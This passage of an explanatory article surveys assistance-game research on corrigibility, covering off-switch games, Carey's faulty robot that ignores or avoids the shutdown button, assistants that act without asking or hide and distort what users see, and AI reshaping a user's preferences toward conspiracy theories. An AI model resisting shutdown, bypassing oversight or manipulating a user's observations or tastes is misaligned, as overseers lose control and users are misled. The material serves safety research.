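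The robot's choice may depend only on its prior. Suppose it can earn 5 points by leaving the human alone and 10 by manipulating her. Dividing the second reward by four would not change her behaviour, but manipulation would then be worth 2.5, less than the 5 for leaving her alone. A commenter asked whether all this was a deal-breaker, since no AI can be expected to work out what somebody wants if she doesn't know herself. Armstrong considers the problem fundamental. The commenter is right that it is no worse for the game than for other ways of inferring values from behaviour, but someone still has to decide what the robot should assume.

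### When a robot lets itself be switched off

A robot that is unsure of θ can have a reason to let people switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the robot three choices: act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce its plan and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the plan is worth 4 points to her and a 30% chance that it is worth −6. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1. If she is rational, she allows the plan only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, which is 1.8 more than acting at once. With a rational human, waiting is never worse than the other two choices, and it is better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. But if she makes the wrong decision with probability ε, waiting is worth only 2.8 − 4.6ε, and the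 robot does better to act at once when ε is above about 39%. If the robot is 95% sure that the plan is good, that threshold falls to about 7%.

Sometimes the robot should bypass the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to put a big red off switch within the child's reach. The robot also gains nothing by waiting for the human if it treats the off switch as a random event, like a lightning strike, rather than as a human decision that depends on whether the plan is good.

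The result assumes that the robot is already trying to maximise the human's reward, which *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls a difficult open problem. It also assumes that the robot's candidate rewards include the true one. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when they don't. In Carey's example, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A safe action is worth 1 to the human, and a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, so either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ.

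The faulty robot expects at least 2 points from the risky action whatever θ is, so it takes that action whatever the human says. In 5% of all cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the human loses 50 points. This lowers her average score by 2.5 points, and the other 95% of cases can raise it by at most 1.9. An off switch doesn't help, because the robot expects 0 points from shutting down and so ignores the instruction. The mistake is in the formula, which the robot treats as certain even if it is uncertain about θ.

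Carey then supposes that the programmers hard-code the robot to shut down when told. The human can now order the safe action, then order a shutdown if the robot disobeys. She gets 1 point from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But the faulty robot will avoid the state in which she can press the button if it can. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes working robots shut down too. A reward equal to what it would otherwise have earned leaves it indifferent, so it will avoid the button if doing so brings even the slightest benefit.

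Carey writes that a wrong prior would cause the same trouble "with trivial modification". Making the set of possible rewards bigger doesn't entirely remove the risk. The Minecraft assistant in *AssistanceZero* handled a vast number of possible goals, but it still relied on a distribution of goals that its designers fixed in advance.

Some modeling errors do less harm than others. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) finds that a robot whose model has extra features still produces more value for its owner than one that blindly obeys, although wrong models can easily affect both value and obedience. As Carey describes it, the paper also proposes a safeguard in which the robot follows orders for a while and checks whether its model predicts them. If the model fails, the robot defers to the human from then on. Carey's counterexample is a robot that cannot tell a good action from a bad one and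 represents both as the same action. It predicts perfectly that the human will order "the action", passes the test, and then performs the bad version every time.

Carey proposes adding a small shutdown module that the robot has no incentive to remove. The module would be simple enough for people to verify and would work even if the prior and the reward function were wrong. Carey thinks such a system could quite feasibly be described within the game. Adding the module seems right, because the proof that the robot will respect an off switch assumes the designers made no mistakes, and people need the switch most when the designers have made one.

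### States the human can never demonstrate

Even with the right candidate reward functions, a robot can go wrong if the human has no way to show it what it needs to know. *CIRL Wireheading* (Tom Everitt, 2017) shows that the game does not always prevent wireheading, though some researchers had hoped it would because its robot treats signals only as evidence. The paper's counterexample has two states, adapted here as the normal and economy modes of a heating system.

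The woman prefers normal mode. Her control panel has two buttons, but in normal mode both do the same thing and neither can switch the system to economy mode, so nothing she does there shows which mode she prefers. In economy mode, one button is meant to return the system to normal mode. She presses it, but a sensor that is faulty only in economy mode records the other button. The robot concludes that she wants to stay in economy mode. After a period of letting her decide, it puts the system in economy mode and keeps it there.

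One commenter asked whether limiting the robot to the woman's actions would help. Everitt replied that the house could also end up in economy mode by chance, and that the robot only needs to be able to keep it there. Waiting for several sources of evidence before trusting its estimate of a state might help the robot, but a group of states whose faulty readings agree would still fool it.

In the game, the woman has an option that isn't used in Everitt's example. Because the two buttons have the same effect in normal mode, she could press one of them to mean "I like it here", as with the routes in the lava game. She and the robot would have to agree on this code, but if she can talk, it would be easier to tell the robot directly. The robot would then have two conflicting pieces of evidence, which might lead it to doubt its sensor.

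### When neither player sees everything

In the 2016 game, only θ is hidden, since both players see the state of the world. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study games in which each player sees only part of the state. They ask whether an assistant that fully shares the human's goals would ever limit what she sees.

An assistant with no private information never needs to interfere with what the human observes. Suppose it tries to install software on a remote machine that keeps no log by default, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which scores 1 point if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, she does best not to run it, which scores 0. With a log, she runs it only after a success, which scores 0.5 on average. The assistant therefore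 turns the log on, even though this exposes its failures. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with RLHF, which earlier work showed can give a model an incentive to hide error messages.

But when the assistant knows something the human doesn't, its best policy may involve interfering with what she sees. In another example, she sees a list of available versions of a software package, and the assistant knows which ones will work with her other software. It can't send her a message, but it can remove items from the list. In every optimal policy pair, it interferes with the list in some way, and the natural solution is to hide the versions that won't work. Each deletion takes information away from her, but if she knows the assistant's policy, she learns more from the shorter list than from the full one. The assistant doesn't need to hide anything if it can tell her which version to pick, though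 in practice messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

An assistant may also interfere to learn θ. Suppose the human has to choose between two computers for a job. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics or ordinary processing, and only a little about who made the chip. If both computers are built for ordinary processing, her choice reveals only which chip maker she prefers. If the assistant makes one of them look like a graphics machine, her choice reveals which type of computer she prefers, and the assistant can use that when it schedules her later jobs. Most people would call this lying. The incentive to do it goes away if she can state her preferences directly.

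Human error is a third reason. A woman must choose between two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. From a long manual she would learn which is right and how much it matters, and from a short summary only which is right. If she chooses by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, she earns 3.86 on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. She earns less with the manual because she sometimes learns from it that the choice matters little, and then she makes more mistakes.

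Emmons and colleagues call this "interference" rather than "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs. Users rarely know the policy, so the distinction may matter little to them.

Private information also weakens the off-switch result. In an example from Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a human wants to delete some files. She knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows whether its code is written for the old version or the new one. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

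| | Legacy code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks permission, the human has to answer without knowing what kind of code the assistant has. She should refuse if she has version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree if she has version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The pair then earn 1 point on average, but they earn 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The best assistant therefore acts without asking half the time, even though the human is perfectly rational.

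If the assistant could tell her which kind of code it had, she could allow exactly the two good combinations, earning 2 points on average. The assistant could then always defer to her. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human more information, giving the assistant less, or allowing limited communication can each make an optimal assistant defer less often. They also point out that the original result requires that asking for her feedback not reduce the payoff, as Freedman and Gleave had shown. In the example with the plan worth 4 or −6, the robot would stop waiting if asking lowered the payoff by more than 1.8 points.

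*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) shows how a human can fail to use an off switch that the robot respects. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf. This is worth 430 points to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is about to give way. She thinks there is a 30% chance that it will give way, which makes the plan worth 49 points to her on average, so she would approve it. The robot's sensors have detected a broken bracket that she doesn't know about. But asking her carries a 100-point penalty and wouldn't change her decision, so the robot goes ahead without asking, and the shelf collapses.

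If the operator and the robot both understood a question from the robot to mean "I have found a hazard", the operator would stop it. Tong calculates that this understanding would be worth an average of 96 points per proposal. The two again need a shared code, although the operator might also start checking more often after seeing a few accidents or after noticing when the robot asks.

### Several people with different wishes

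Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mentioned a robot that serves a group with competing objectives as an interesting extension of their game. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) studied this case in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* and found that people may have a reason to mislead the robot by exaggerating their preferences. In the two-player game, the human has no such reason, because she shares the robot's reward and can only lose by leaving it with a false belief about θ.

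Suppose five people cook for themselves for a while, and the robot then takes over and makes whichever dish the most people cooked. Two cook salad and two cook pasta. Ann, the fifth, likes soup best (3 points a meal), then salad (2), and dislikes pasta (0). If she cooks soup, salad and pasta tie and the robot tosses a coin, so its meals are worth 1 point each to her on average. If she cooks salad, salad wins and the robot's meals are worth 2 points each to her. She loses 1 point for every salad she makes herself and gains 1 for every meal the robot makes. She therefore does better by pretending to prefer salad if the robot will cook more meals than she does.

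Gibbard's theorem, a result about voting, implies that a cleverer rule won't fix this in general. With three or more possible outcomes, any deterministic rule that doesn't let one person dictate the result will sometimes reward people for acting strategically. In a second paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) avoid this problem by making people lose reward when they pretend to have different preferences. If people earn a large enough share of the total reward through their own work, that work reveals their true preferences, as Ann's does when she cooks at least as many meals as the robot. This solution works for a robot that helps out a little but is least useful for one that does nearly everything.

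More recent work finds that honest reporting isn't enough to resolve conflicts between parties' rewards. *The Alignment Game* (2025) studies two parties with different rewards who shape the same model over many rounds of curation. It proves that neither can gain by misreporting its reward, but also that fairness, symmetric influence and coverage are mutually incompatible. A survey, *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), describes another approach by Klassen and colleagues that judges each party's satisfaction over a whole course of events instead of after each output. Ann might then accept pasta on Monday if there was soup on Tuesday.

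### Preferences that change

A person's preferences at two different times can conflict much as two people's can. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* models θ, the person's reward parameters, as something the AI's actions can change, by replacing the usual transition probabilities with T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a). In its main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob currently values this at −100 a day, but after one day of it he would become a believer and value it at 100 a day.

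An AI that scores each day by Bob's tastes on that day will convert him if it has more than two days, because the gains on later days outweigh the loss on the first. Recommender systems trained on clicks come closest to this objective. An AI that always scores by Bob's original tastes won't convert him, but if he was already a believer when they met, it will keep him one permanently. Training a model on a reward learned once at the start can have this effect.

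Although Bob's case seems easy to judge, we can't tell from the numbers which tastes should count. The same numbers would fit an AI that persuaded a child to practise the piano, which she hated at first and later loved, and many parents would welcome that influence.

Changes in preference also limit what human and robot can learn together. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' guarantees for their repeated game hold only if the whole sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins. If an adversary picks each preference in response to earlier play, the players' shortfall per round against the best fixed pair of policies never shrinks to zero. The researchers prove this for a game in which the robot has to name the human's preference and she has one fewer signal than there are preferences. With ten preferences and nine signals, the best fixed pair succeeds in at least 90% of rounds, and the players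 score at least 0.4 points per round less. A person whose tastes drift isn't an adversary, so this is a worst case, but it rules out a general guarantee for preferences that react to the robot.

*Constructive Alignment* proposes to limit the robot's influence without deciding which preferences are right. A designer would compare how the person's preferences develop around the robot with how they would have developed under a baseline policy. The robot would have to keep the total difference below one limit and the change at each step below another. For the robot that makes the coffee a little stronger every week, the baseline might be a robot that never changes the recipe. The limits would then keep the first robot from raising the person's intake from one cup a day to three.

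The result depends on the baseline. *Constructive Alignment* suggests that the right baseline for an AI that teaches may be a human tutor, who also changes what pupils want. If the baseline were instead a pupil left alone, the same limits could prevent the AI from teaching her to love a subject. The designer has to choose between these baselines, and the pupil's behaviour does not determine which is right.
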